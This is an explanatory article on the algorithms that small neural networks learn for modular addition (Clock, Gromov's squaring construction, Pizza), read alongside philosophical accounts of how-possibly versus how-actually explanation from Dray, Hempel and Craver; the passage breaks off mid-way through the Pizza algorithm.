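# Catalogs of the algorithms neural networks can learn for one task, and when they explain a particular network

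## Small networks that learn arithmetic, and what a catalog of their algorithms is

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. People write the training procedure that sets the weights automatically from examples, but nobody writes the method the finished network uses to answer a question. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the network's method from its weights and internal activity.

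Small networks that learn a single arithmetic task are a standard test case for this work because researchers can list every possible question and its answer, and can inspect every weight. Even in these networks, different groups have reported different algorithms for the same sums. Together, the reports form a catalog, which is a list of the algorithms that networks use, or could use, for one task.

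### Addition on a clock face

Three hours after ten o'clock, a clock shows one. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12) and call 12 the modulus. They number the hours from 0 to 11, so twelve o'clock counts as 0. Modular addition with modulus p takes two numbers between 0 and p − 1, adds them, and returns the remainder after division by p. Most of the experiments use a prime modulus, such as 59 or 113.

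All the sums for one modulus fit in a square table, with 144 cells for the 12-hour clock and 12,769 for modulus 113. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) showed a network some of the cells in such a table and tested whether it could fill in the rest, which they compare to solving a Sudoku. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input indicates that 7 comes after 6, or even that the symbols stand for numbers, so any order the network learns must come from the pattern of the table.

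### From two symbols to an answer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the design behind today's language models. Its input is a row of three symbols: a, b and an equals sign. The network computes its answer in four stages.

The embedding is a lookup table that holds a list of 128 numbers for each symbol. The network then adds another stored list that encodes the symbol's position in the row.

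Attention then moves information between positions in the row. The network produces its answer at the equals sign, where the list at first contains no information about a or b. Each of four attention heads computes two shares, one for each number, that sum almost exactly to one. The head mixes transformed copies of the two numbers' lists in those proportions and adds the result to the list at the equals sign. Because the shares depend on a and b, a head can in effect multiply a quantity taken from one number by a quantity taken from the other.

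The next layer has 512 neurons. Each takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers, adds a constant, and applies ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which changes negative results to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a step like this, a layer of neurons could only do what a single weighted sum can do.

Last, the network computes 113 weighted sums of the neurons' outputs, one for each possible answer. These sums are called logits, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

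Some experiments leave attention out. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, used a network so plain that one line describes it completely:

logit(c) = sum over all neurons m of out_m(c) × max(0, in_m(a) + in_m(b))

Each neuron stores one input weight and one output weight for every number. It adds the input weights for a and b, replaces a negative total with zero, and multiplies the result by the output weight for c to get its contribution to each candidate answer c. With modulus 23 and 512 neurons, the network has 23,552 weights.

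### Training, seeds and two runs that differ inside

Training starts with random weights and runs for thousands of rounds. Each round measures the loss, a penalty that shrinks as the network puts more probability on the right answers, and then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Many set-ups add weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the table for 40,000 rounds and tested on the remaining pairs.

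Power and colleagues found that in such experiments a network can answer its training examples perfectly, do poorly on unseen ones for a long time, and then improve steeply on them. They called this pattern grokking. In their run on division modulo 97, accuracy came close to perfect on the training equations within a thousand steps, but took nearly a million steps to do so on the rest.

A single number, the seed, determines the random choices in a training run, including the initial weights. Two networks trained the same way from different seeds can be equally accurate and still differ inside. Describing that difference requires the idea of a circle's frequency, which is how many times the numbers go around the circle as they run from 0 to the modulus. On an ordinary clock face, they go around once. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks store the numbers as positions on several circles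 at once, each with a different frequency. At frequency 5 on a twelve-hour clock, each step from one number to the next covers 150 degrees instead of 30.

Five runs of the transformer with modulus 113, alike in everything except the seed, ended as follows:

| Run | Loss on unseen pairs | Frequencies in use |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
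| Seed 2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

The five runs have nearly equal losses, but no frequency occurs in more than two of them. Each of the four additional runs also depends on its own frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues deleted those frequencies from a run's logits, its loss rose to 6.5 or more, which is worse than guessing.

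He and colleagues explain how the seed has this effect in their simpler network. At the start, a neuron's random input weights contain a little of every frequency. During training, the frequency that began strongest, with its input and output waves best aligned, grows fastest and comes to dominate the others in that neuron. The trained weights trace a single smooth wave, and which wave depends on the random starting weights.

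The differences appear in the networks' output scores, called logits, as well as in their weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares modular-addition networks that had the same training data and differed only in their initial weights. Their logits correlated at just 0.446, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

The five runs described so far differ in their settings, but Nanda and colleagues hold that they all carry out the same algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) claim in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to a network's design or initial weights can produce different algorithms. They call two of these Clock and Pizza, and both reach perfect accuracy. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that these two are different algorithms. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an algorithm.

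### Function, algorithm and implementation

"What the network does" can mean its function, its algorithm, or its implementation. The function matches each pair of inputs with an answer. The algorithm consists of the steps and intermediate quantities that lead from the inputs to the answer. The implementation is the particular weights and neurons that carry out those steps.

The division follows the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 proposed three levels for studying any system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his levels to neural networks. Marr's top level is somewhat broader than a function, since it also covers what an ideal solution to the problem would be.

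Two different algorithms can add numbers on a 12-hour clock. To add a and b, the first looks up the cell in row a and column b of a stored table of all 144 sums. The second converts each number to an angle at 30 degrees per hour, adds the angles, drops any full turns, and converts the result back to an hour. For 9 + 8, the angles are 270 and 240 degrees, which add to 510. Dropping a full turn leaves 150 degrees, or 5 o'clock, which matches the table's entry. The two methods agree on all 144 pairs, so they compute the same function with different algorithms.

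Looking up sums in a table and adding angles give the same correct answers, but the two algorithms produce different errors when damaged. Changing one cell of the table makes exactly one sum wrong, while shifting the stored angle for 9 by one hour makes every sum that contains a 9 wrong, which is 23 of the 144. A measurable pattern like this, in the weights, activations or outputs, is a signature of the algorithm that predicts it.

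Held-out pairs provide a weaker test, which can help distinguish a rule from memorization but not one rule from another. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses modular addition as a test case for the difference between memorized pairs and a rule, because a rule applies the same procedure to every pair and so should succeed on all of them. A network that had only stored its training pairs would fail on the others, so success on held-out pairs is strong evidence against plain memorization. He and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the complete table, with nothing held out, so they had to rely on the weights to show that their networks do more than store it.

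One algorithm can have many implementations, just as one function can have several algorithms. For example, swapping two neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but no step of the computation. The five runs in the table above are a less trivial example, if Nanda and colleagues are right that they share an algorithm.

An account of the implementation alone is easy to get. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that anyone with the weights can write down every multiplication and addition the network performs on a given input. This trace amounts to a proof that the network gives the output it does, but it is long and rarely illuminating. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, similarly say that a complete mathematical description of a language model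 would, on its own, explain nothing about the model's behavior in a specific context. The one-line formula for the plain network is a small example. It is exact, and with its 23,552 numbers filled in it gives every answer, but a reader still cannot tell from it why the highest score falls on the right sum.

### Groups, cosets and permutations

Several of the reported algorithms use a little group theory. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The operation must be associative, which means that the placement of brackets doesn't change the result. The set must also have an identity element, which leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, and each element must have an inverse, which combines with it to give the identity. For example, the numbers 0 to 5 with addition modulo 6 form the cyclic group of six elements. Its identity is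 0, and the inverse of 2 is 4 because 2 + 4 = 6, which is 0 modulo 6.

Renaming a group's elements doesn't change its structure. The numbers 1 to 6 under multiplication modulo 7 form the same group as the numbers 0 to 5 under addition modulo 6, because each of the numbers 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7, and multiplying powers means adding exponents. Power and colleagues note that for a network that receives only symbols, multiplication modulo a prime p, with zero left out, is the same task as addition modulo p − 1.

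A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group under the same operation. In the six-element group, {0, 3} is a subgroup, since 3 + 3 = 0. Adding a fixed number to both its members gives a coset of the subgroup, and the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} divide up the whole group. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, and argue that neurons in modular-addition networks respond to sets that are roughly cosets.

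Cosets make it possible to calculate a sum in parts. Any member of {1, 4} plus any member of {2, 5} lands in {0, 3}, so knowing the blocks of the two inputs narrows the six possible answers to two. The subgroup {0, 2, 4} splits the same group into even and odd numbers, and the parity of the inputs determines which of the two answers is right. For 4 + 5, the blocks leave 0 or 3, and the answer is 3 because an even number plus an odd one is odd. This is another algorithm for the same function. It is related to circles because at frequency 2, the numbers 0 and 3 fall on the same point, as do 1 and 4, and 2 and 5, so a number's position on that circle gives its block and nothing else.

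A permutation is a rearrangement of a list, and composing two permutations means carrying out one and then the other. The order matters. Swapping the first two places of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while swapping the last two first gives CAB. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group whose composition table has 14,400 cells. The 24 permutations that leave the last object in place form a subgroup. Because order matters, its cosets can divide all 120 permutations into five blocks of 24 in two different ways, either by which object ends up in the last place or by where the last object goes.

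Power and colleagues included this table among their tasks. When they plotted the output weights of one network that had learned it, the permutations formed clusters, each of which was a coset of a subgroup. The plot shows that the network's weights reflect the structure of the group, but not how the network uses that structure to compute.

### Entries, and two questions about them

Each entry in a catalog describes one algorithm precisely enough to test against a network's weights. It has to state how the network encodes a and b, which quantities the neurons compute from them, and how the network produces the logits from those quantities. A looser description, such as "the network adds angles", does not predict signatures that a given network might lack. Zhong and colleagues came close to proposing catalogs as a research aim when they called for the study of "algorithmic phase spaces, not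 just single algorithmic solutions", meaning maps of which algorithm arises under which training conditions.

For addition on the clock, the stored table and angle addition already make a catalog of two entries. Suppose a trained network gets all 144 sums right. Each entry describes a way a network could do that, which philosophers of science would call a how-possibly explanation. One question is how such a catalog is useful before anyone has looked inside the network. The other is when an entry explains this particular network, the target network, rather than some other network that would give the same answers. The perfect score doesn't show which entry applies, because either algorithm would produce it.

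## What philosophers mean by a how-possibly explanation

William Dray, a philosopher of history, introduced how-possibly explanations in the 1950s as a counterexample to the leading theory of explanation. In *Laws and Explanation in History*, Dray (1957) called that theory the covering law model. Under this model, people explain an event by showing that it follows from a general law and the facts of the case. For example, a copper rod grew longer because someone heated it and copper rods lengthen when heated. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science who defended the model, thought historians' explanations have the same form, except that historians leave the laws vague or don't mention them.

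### The fielder's ladder

Dray's main example is a baseball game on the radio. The announcer described a long fly ball heading for the upper part of the centre-field fence, then reported that the fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high could not see how the catch was possible, but spectators could see that the fielder had run up the ladder of the scorekeeper's platform behind centre field.

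The ladder explains the catch without any law about how often fielders catch such balls or any account of the fielder's motives. In the chapter *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, Dray asks why this fact explains the catch when so many other facts about the game do not. He answers that it removes a particular obstacle. The listeners trusted the announcer, but they also believed that nobody can jump twenty feet, which seemed to rule out the catch. Once they hear about the ladder, they have no reason left to think the catch impossible.

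Dray contrasts this with explaining "why-necessarily", which means showing that an event had to happen when the person asking may have supposed that it didn't have to. Someone who asks how the event could have happened supposes that it was impossible, and only needs to learn that nothing ruled it out. How-possibly explanations also apply to events that involve no human choice. For example, a regular visitor to a ski resort who hears that an avalanche has destroyed it might object that those hills never get enough snow. An account of that year's exceptional winter would answer the objection.

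Some "how" questions don't call for a how-possibly explanation. Someone who asks "How do you change a tyre?" wants a method. Other people who ask "how" want to know the stages by which something came about. Dray puts the answers to those questions closer to explanations of why, since a complete account of the stages would make the outcome about as predictable as an explanation of why would. Someone who asks "How does this network add?" may be expressing disbelief that a network could learn to add from arbitrary symbols, or may want to know the steps.

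Later writers often use "how-possibly" for an account that may well be false, but the explanation in Dray's example is true, since the fielder really did climb the ladder. It includes only enough to resolve the puzzle.

### Hempel's reply

Dray argued that the ladder fully explains how the fielder could have reached the ball, even though it did not guarantee the catch. He expected the objection that a complete explanation must add conditions and laws until the catch follows from them. He replied that these additions would answer the separate question of why the fielder made the catch, which people can always go on to ask.

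Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, accepted that people ask such questions, but assigned them to the pragmatics of explanation, which depends on the beliefs and interests of the person asking. In his example, a friend reports that a teaspoon melted in a cup of hot punch, and the listener objects that metal does not melt at such a low temperature. It might be enough to reply that some metals do, such as Wood's alloy. A full covering-law explanation would also have to establish that this spoon was made of Wood's alloy, as some joke spoons are.

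John Passmore argued in a review of Dray's book that any answer to a how-possibly question, unless it is a guess, is a sketch of a why-necessarily explanation. Hempel thought this was basically right, though he wanted to include explanations that make an event only probable. But he also gave a case that doesn't fit. Someone who believes that spilling salt always brings bad luck within three days may ask how they could have escaped it. The answer is that the belief is false, and no further explanation is available of why they had to escape bad luck.

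The salt case supports Dray on a narrow point, since an answer can remove someone's puzzlement without being part of any why-explanation. But it doesn't describe a way for anything to work, so it is a poor model for a catalog entry, and the teaspoon is a better one. The fact that some metals melt in hot punch shows the listener how a spoon could melt. The claim that the friend's spoon was made of such a metal needs different evidence, since anyone can establish the melting point of Wood's alloy without seeing the spoon.

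### The mechanists' scale

Much of the later discussion comes from the new mechanists, philosophers who based their view of explanation on case studies in biology and neuroscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition, on which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for it. On this view, an explanation has to convey how the system works. Franklin-Hall (2016) notes in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that the mechanists expect it to do so through a largely true model of that system.

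Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, introduced a distinction between how-possibly, how-plausibly and how-actually descriptions of mechanisms. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, arranges them on a scale. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that would produce the phenomenon if they existed, though the modeler may have no idea whether they do. A how-plausibly model is more or less consistent with what researchers know about the system's parts, activities and organization. A how-actually model describes the parts, activities and organization that in fact produce the phenomenon. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way, so describing the sticks does not explain how they do it.

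Craver's main case is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve impulse. A nerve impulse is a brief swing in the voltage across a cell's membrane that occurs when sodium and potassium ions flow through it. The model's equations reproduce the impulse's shape, speed and threshold, among other features. The term for the sodium current contains the factor m³h, which has a natural physical reading in which three particles must each move into place before sodium can flow, and a fourth can block it. On this reading, m is the chance that a given one of the three is in place, h is the chance that the fourth is not blocking, and m³h is the chance that sodium can pass.

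Hodgkin and Huxley had this picture of moving particles in mind but did not claim that their results supported it. They wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism", because equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the cell's behavior equally well. Craver classes the picture as at most a how-possibly sketch. Bertil Hille and others later proposed that ions pass through protein channels with gates. Older colleagues were wary of the word "channel" for years, until biochemists isolated the proteins and worked out their structure.

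Craver requires a how-actually explanation to do much more than produce the right output under normal conditions. It must also cover the conditions under which the phenomenon fails, such as the presence of tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels. It must cover how the impulse changes with the diameter of the nerve fiber, what happens under artificial laboratory conditions, and even by-products of the mechanism. For example, when sodium channels open, a tiny amount of charge moves within the membrane. This charge appears to play no part in the cell's signaling, but a model that cannot account for it does not describe the actual channel.

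The parts in the model must also be real. Craver's tests are whether a part has a stable set of properties, whether researchers can detect it with several independent methods, whether they can use it to change other things, whether it exists under the conditions in question, and whether it is relevant to the phenomenon. If an activity connects two parts, an experimenter should be able to change one by changing the other. Finally, the model must get the arrangement right, including where the parts are and when each acts.

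Robert Brandon, a philosopher of biology, had earlier described a similar progression for adaptations. To explain a trait as an adaptation, a biologist needs evidence that selection took place, an ecological reason why one variant did better than another, evidence that offspring inherit the difference, facts about the population's structure, and knowledge of which form of the trait came first. If the biologist has to guess at some of these, the result is a how-possibly explanation. It moves toward a how-actually explanation as evidence replaces the guesses.

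Craver describes a second scale, from a sketch with gaps to an ideally complete description. Words such as "encode" and "represent" can hide the gaps by naming a step without explaining it. Gervais and Weber (2013), in *Plausibility versus richness in mechanistic models*, argue that mechanists tend to conflate plausibility, the probability that what a model asserts is correct, with richness, the amount of detail it gives. A model can have either one without the other. Gervais and Weber add that a model needs richness about a mechanism's activities to explain, but not about its entities.

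The full trace of a network's arithmetic is correct and as detailed as a description can be, but it explains little. Craver similarly expects that ideally complete descriptions of mechanisms would be unilluminating to human beings. Researchers who look for a network's algorithm therefore want an account that omits most of the detail but is still true of the network.

### Two invented algorithms

Two invented algorithms for the 12-hour clock will help test these views. Both run on the plain network from the previous section, whose neurons replace negative totals with zero.

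Algorithm A stores the table in 78 neurons, one for each of the 66 pairs of different numbers and one for each of the 12 doubles. The neuron for 8 and 9 has an input weight of 1 for those two numbers and −3 for all others, so it responds only if each input is 8 or 9. Its output weight for the answer 5 is 1, so it adds 2 to that answer's logit when it responds. On 8 + 8, the eleven pair neurons that involve 8 all respond, and each adds 2 to the logit of a different wrong answer. The neuron for the double 8 corrects for this by adding 4 to the right answer's logit.

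Algorithm B stores no sums. It adds the numbers in the ordinary way and subtracts 12 if the total is 12 or more, and it needs only four neurons:

| Neuron | Input weight for the number x | Output weight for the answer c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 2c |
| 2 | x − 5.5 | −24c |
| 3 | x − 6 | 24c |
| 4 | 0.5 | −c² |

Call the ordinary total t. Neuron 1 outputs t. Neuron 2 outputs the amount by which t exceeds 11, and neuron 3 the amount by which it exceeds 12, or zero if it doesn't. The difference between these two outputs is 0 when t is 11 or less and 1 when t is 12 or more, so together the first three neurons contribute 2c × s to the logit, where s is the correct remainder. Neuron 4 always outputs 1 and contributes −c². The result is

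logit(c) = 2cs − c² = s² − (c − s)²

which is highest when c equals s. For 9 + 8, the neurons output 17, 6, 5 and 1, and the logit comes to 10c − c². That gives 24 points to 4 o'clock, 25 to 5 o'clock and 24 to 6 o'clock.

Algorithm B also works as an explanation in Dray's original sense. Its four neurons have 96 weights in total, while the table has 144 cells. Someone who assumed that a network must store each sum separately would think four neurons could not possibly get all the sums right. Like the ladder, the subtraction of 12 is the fact that this person overlooked.

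A network with 512 neurons can run either algorithm, with the weights of unused neurons set to zero. Both algorithms give the right answer on all 144 pairs, but deleting a neuron affects them differently. A network that runs A fails only on 8 + 9 and 9 + 8 if the neuron for 8 and 9 is deleted. Deleting neuron 2 from a network that runs B makes it wrongly answer 11 to all 66 sums that reach or pass twelve o'clock.

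### Is only the evidence missing?

Brandon thought a how-possibly explanation is a how-actually explanation that still lacks evidence, and Craver's scale suggests a similar view. Dray thought a how-possibly explanation was a complete answer to its own question. The two algorithms suggest that each side is right about a different claim.

Suppose researchers train a 512-neuron network, Network 1, and establish that it runs algorithm B. Algorithm A is then false as an account of Network 1, but it still describes a way for a network of this form to answer all 144 questions. A reader can check this with pencil and paper, and no finding about Network 1 could overturn it. The claim that A is possible therefore rests on its own evidence, not just on weak evidence that A is actual.

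In *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, Verreault-Julien (2018) holds that how-possibly explanations establish claims about possible explanations, while how-actually explanations establish claims about actual ones. A model provides evidence for such claims, and the amount of evidence doesn't determine which kind of claim it supports. For example, there can be conclusive evidence that a network could run algorithm A without any evidence that it does.

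The view that only evidence is missing fits better when someone proposes B for a new network whose internals nobody has examined. The proposal is a claim about that network from the start, and it becomes more or less plausible as results come in. Most of Craver's examples are of this type, because Hille and his colleagues wanted to know how real nerve cells work and would have had little interest in a merely possible mechanism.

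Distinguishing the different uses of the term resolves part of the dispute. *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* (Persson, 2011) identifies three and argues that each has a place in science. The first kind of explanation shows that an event does not conflict with what people believed beforehand, often by changing some of those beliefs, as with the fielder's ladder. The second offers a potential account of how something works, usually along with several alternatives, and leaves open which of them is true. The third gives a partial account of a mechanism that really did produce the phenomenon. A catalog of algorithms is a clear example of the second kind. A researcher who has found that Network 1 subtracts 12, but not yet how it computes the subtraction, has an explanation of the third kind. Someone who has only the catalog might also claim to have a how-possibly explanation, but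 only the researcher would be claiming something about Network 1.

Patrick Forber, another philosopher of biology, separates global from local how-possibly explanations. A global one shows what evolution could produce in an idealized population, given general constraints on biological processes. A local one concerns a particular species or trait and must fit what biologists already know about it. Forber connects this distinction to testing, since biologists need to know which explanations are possible to decide which are serious rivals. The distinction also applies to networks. A and B are both possible for the plain design in general, but a target network with only ten neurons can't use the version of A that needs 78, so an experiment to tell that version apart from B would be unnecessary.

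Brainard (2020), in *How to Explain How-Possibly*, distinguishes demonstrating that something is possible from explaining how it is possible. A network that answers all 144 questions correctly demonstrates that some set of weights can do so, but someone who knows only its score still has no idea how. On Brainard's account, a how-possibly explanation must be a potential explanation of why the thing is actually so, and it must also relieve the recipient's "imaginative frustration" by enabling them to imagine how the thing could be so.

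Brainard's distinction is useful for catalogs because it rules out entries that only report success. The requirement about imagination is harder to apply. A specialist who already knew a trick like B's would feel no frustration, so the same description would be a how-possibly explanation for a newcomer but not for the specialist. This kind of dependence on the audience led Hempel to treat such explanations as pragmatic. For a catalog, it seems better to require that an entry state the steps, whether or not a particular reader was puzzled before. Philosophers also dispute whether such explanations give understanding, and *Understanding and how-possibly explanations* (2025) tries to settle this.

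### Possible at one level, actual at another

In some dry regions, vegetation grows in regular bands separated by bare ground, a pattern called tiger bush. Simple computer models can produce similar stripes. Bokulich (2014), in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, argues that whether such a model explains the real stripes depends on how abstractly scientists frame the phenomenon. A general pattern of interaction, in which plants help their near neighbors and compete with more distant ones, may be the actual explanation of why stripes form at all. But a model that adds a specific process by which water reaches the plants may be only a possible explanation of the stripes on a particular hillside.

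Doubling the input weights of neuron 2 in algorithm B and halving its output weights leaves every logit unchanged. If Network 1 has these altered weights, it still "adds the numbers and subtracts 12 if the total is 12 or more", but its weights don't match the table above. Anyone who asks whether B is the how-actually explanation of Network 1 therefore has to specify whether B means the steps or the exact weights.

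A description may be too abstract to distinguish between networks. For example, "combines the two numbers and picks the right answer" is true of any network that scores 144 out of 144, including one that runs A, so it cannot explain how these networks differ. An entry must be abstract enough to still apply after changes that don't affect the steps, such as doubling the weights, and specific enough to exclude some accurate networks.

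### Four grades of possibility

"The network could use algorithm B" can mean several things, some much easier to establish than others. The four grades of possibility below separate these meanings, from the weakest claim to the strongest. The grades are meant for trained networks, and none of the philosophers above proposed them.

| Claim | What would establish it for algorithm B |
|---|---|
| Some weights would run the algorithm | One set of weights that does, even if a person chose them by hand |
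| Training can reach it | A proof that training from some starting weights ends in B, or a run that does |
| Some trained network uses it | Evidence from inside one trained network |
| The target network uses it | Evidence from inside the target network |

Each claim is about one network design and one training procedure. If the target network came from that procedure, each claim in the table implies those above it. For example, if the target network uses B, then at least one trained network uses B, so training can produce a network that uses B, and some setting of the weights implements B. None of these implications holds in reverse.

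The four neurons of algorithm B show that some weights would run it, but not whether training would find those weights. Training from random weights might always reach another method first and stay there. Starting a run from B's own weights and observing that they stay in place would show that B is stable. It would not show that training finds B from random weights, so it helps only if the training procedure in question allows a start from B's weights.

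Researchers often show that training can reach an algorithm by finding a trained network that uses it, so a single experiment supports both claims. A theory of training can support the first claim alone if it predicts an algorithm that nobody has found yet. But the first claim is weak, because it would be true even of an algorithm that appears once in a million seeds. Readers of a catalog can't tell such an algorithm from a common one unless the catalog also records how often each appears.

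For a given target network, the first three claims in the table make an entry a how-possibly explanation at most, and only the last makes it a how-actually explanation. Craver's how-plausibly has no row because it describes how well the evidence so far supports the claim that the target network uses the algorithm. That support can be weak or strong for any entry.

The table also has no row for Dray's why-necessarily explanation. Someone could know for certain that Network 1 runs B and still not know why training produced B rather than A. To answer that, they would have to trace the outcome back to the starting weights and training procedure, as He and colleagues did when they explained how a neuron's initial weights determine its frequency.

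Now suppose researchers train a second network from a different seed. Network 2 also gets all 144 sums right, and nobody has looked inside it. The same description of Algorithm B is a how-actually explanation of Network 1 but a how-possibly explanation of Network 2. The researchers know that some trained network uses B, while they know only that some weights would run A. That may make B the better guess for Network 2, and finding B in many similar networks would strengthen that guess. But the only evidence from Network 2 itself is its perfect score, which either algorithm would produce.

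If the researchers then examine Network 2 and find that it uses A, their explanation of Network 1 doesn't change. A is the how-actually explanation of Network 2, and B is false of it. Before they examine a third network, they already know that one trained network uses A and another uses B.

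## The algorithms reported for modular addition

Most of the algorithms that researchers have reported for modular addition work with circles, unlike the invented algorithms A and B. The main reports date from 2023 and 2024, and later work disputes some of their claims. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, for example, argue that Clock and Pizza networks share one mechanism.

### Clock (2023)

The first entry comes from Nanda and colleagues, who called it Fourier multiplication. Zhong and colleagues renamed it Clock because it adds angles, as on a clock face. Write w for the angle between one number and the next on a circle. With frequency k and modulus p, w is 360k/p degrees, so it is 30 degrees for frequency 1 on a 12-hour clock. The algorithm has three steps:

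1. The embedding places each number on the circle, a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b at (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Attention and the neurons compute the point for the sum, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. The output weights compare that point with the point for each candidate answer c, which gives logit(c) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

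A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at an angle of zero, so the right answer gets the highest logit. For 10 + 3 on the 12-hour clock, the answer 1 gets a logit of 1, its neighbors 0 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, directly opposite 1 on the clock, gets −1.

With a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the best wrong answer, and the gap shrinks as the modulus grows. With modulus 113 and frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two logits rules it out. An answer that is 16 too high scores well at both of these frequencies, but well below zero at frequency 52. Nanda and colleagues give this small gap as the reason their networks run several copies of the algorithm at different frequencies and add up the logits. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) tracks the strength of every frequency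 during training and finds that a few persist while the rest quickly fall to zero.

The evidence for Clock comes from measuring and then altering each stage of the computation in the main run's network. The embedding noticeably uses only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later stages use five of those six. The weights from the neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of cosine and sine waves at those five frequencies, with a residual under 0.55% of the weights' total size. Each of these ten waves multiplies a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. If the network runs Clock, the ten sums should be the cosine and sine of w(a + b) at each frequency. Those functions account for 93% to 98% of the variation in the sums.

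Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, deleting or replacing parts of the network to find out what its performance depends on. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten weighted sums from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines of one frequency raised the loss by only 3%.

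These results are strong evidence that the main run computes with sums of angles at five frequencies, but weaker evidence about how it gets those sums from a and b. Step 2 requires multiplying a quantity taken from a by one taken from b. An attention head can do this, but only two of the four heads do so in the main run, one for frequency 35 and the other for frequency 52. The other two heads strengthen all five frequencies without multiplying. So the neurons must compute the products for the remaining three frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues did not work out how.

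Nanda and colleagues claimed that the networks they examined use Clock, which is the highest grade of possibility. They repeated some of the measurements on networks with other moduli, depths and amounts of training data, and concluded that every network that generalized after training with weight decay used some variation of Clock.

### Gromov's hand-derived weights (2023)

Squaring is another way to multiply, because (x + y)² contains the product 2xy. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used this to derive a complete set of weights by hand. The network has no attention, and its neurons square their totals instead of applying ReLU. Each neuron has one frequency and two phases, r and s, which shift its waves along the number line:

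neuron(a, b) = (cos(wa + r) + cos(wb + s))²

output weight for c = cos(wc + r + s)

Expanding the square produces several terms, including cos(w(a + b) + r + s). Multiplying this term by the output weight gives ½ cos(w(a + b − c)), in which the phases cancel, plus a remainder that still contains phases. The other terms also contain phases after this multiplication. If the phases are random, the terms with phases nearly cancel when summed over many neurons, while the phase-free terms add up.

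The result is the Clock logit summed over every frequency instead of a handful. Modulus 97 has 48 frequencies, so if all have equal weight, the right answer gets a total of 48 and every wrong answer gets −0.5.

A construction like this shows that some weights would run the algorithm, which is the lowest grade of possibility. The construction needs a wide network because the cancellation improves with the number of neurons. Gromov also claimed that training finds nearly the same weights. In networks trained with two different methods, the weights formed waves, and each neuron's output phase was close to the sum of its two input phases. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the hand-derived weights, because training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random ones.

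Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Gromov showed only that each neuron's weights have roughly a single frequency, which does not establish that the network runs this algorithm. Gromov also measured the phases, so the evidence is stronger than they suggest. But it shows only that the trained weights resemble the algorithm's weights, and Gromov did not run ablations like those of Nanda and colleagues.

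The later paper *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports qualitatively similar weights in networks that learned to add four numbers. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about networks with at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons. If the weights of such a network maximize the margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong one, then each neuron has a single frequency, the phases add up as in Gromov's weights, and every frequency appears. The theorem gives a reason to expect training to favor these weights, but a network whose training stops short of the maximum margin need not have them.

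### Pizza (2023)

Neither way of multiplying is available to the network that Zhong and colleagues call Model A. It is a one-layer transformer with ReLU neurons and constant attention, which always combines the two numbers in equal shares. It nevertheless learned to answer every sum with modulus 59. To explain how, Zhong and colleagues described a second algorithm, Pizza:

1. The embedding places a and b on a circle, as in Clock.
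2. Attention averages the two points. The average lies inside the circle, at cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).
3. The neurons double the angle of this point, giving approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × (cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b))).
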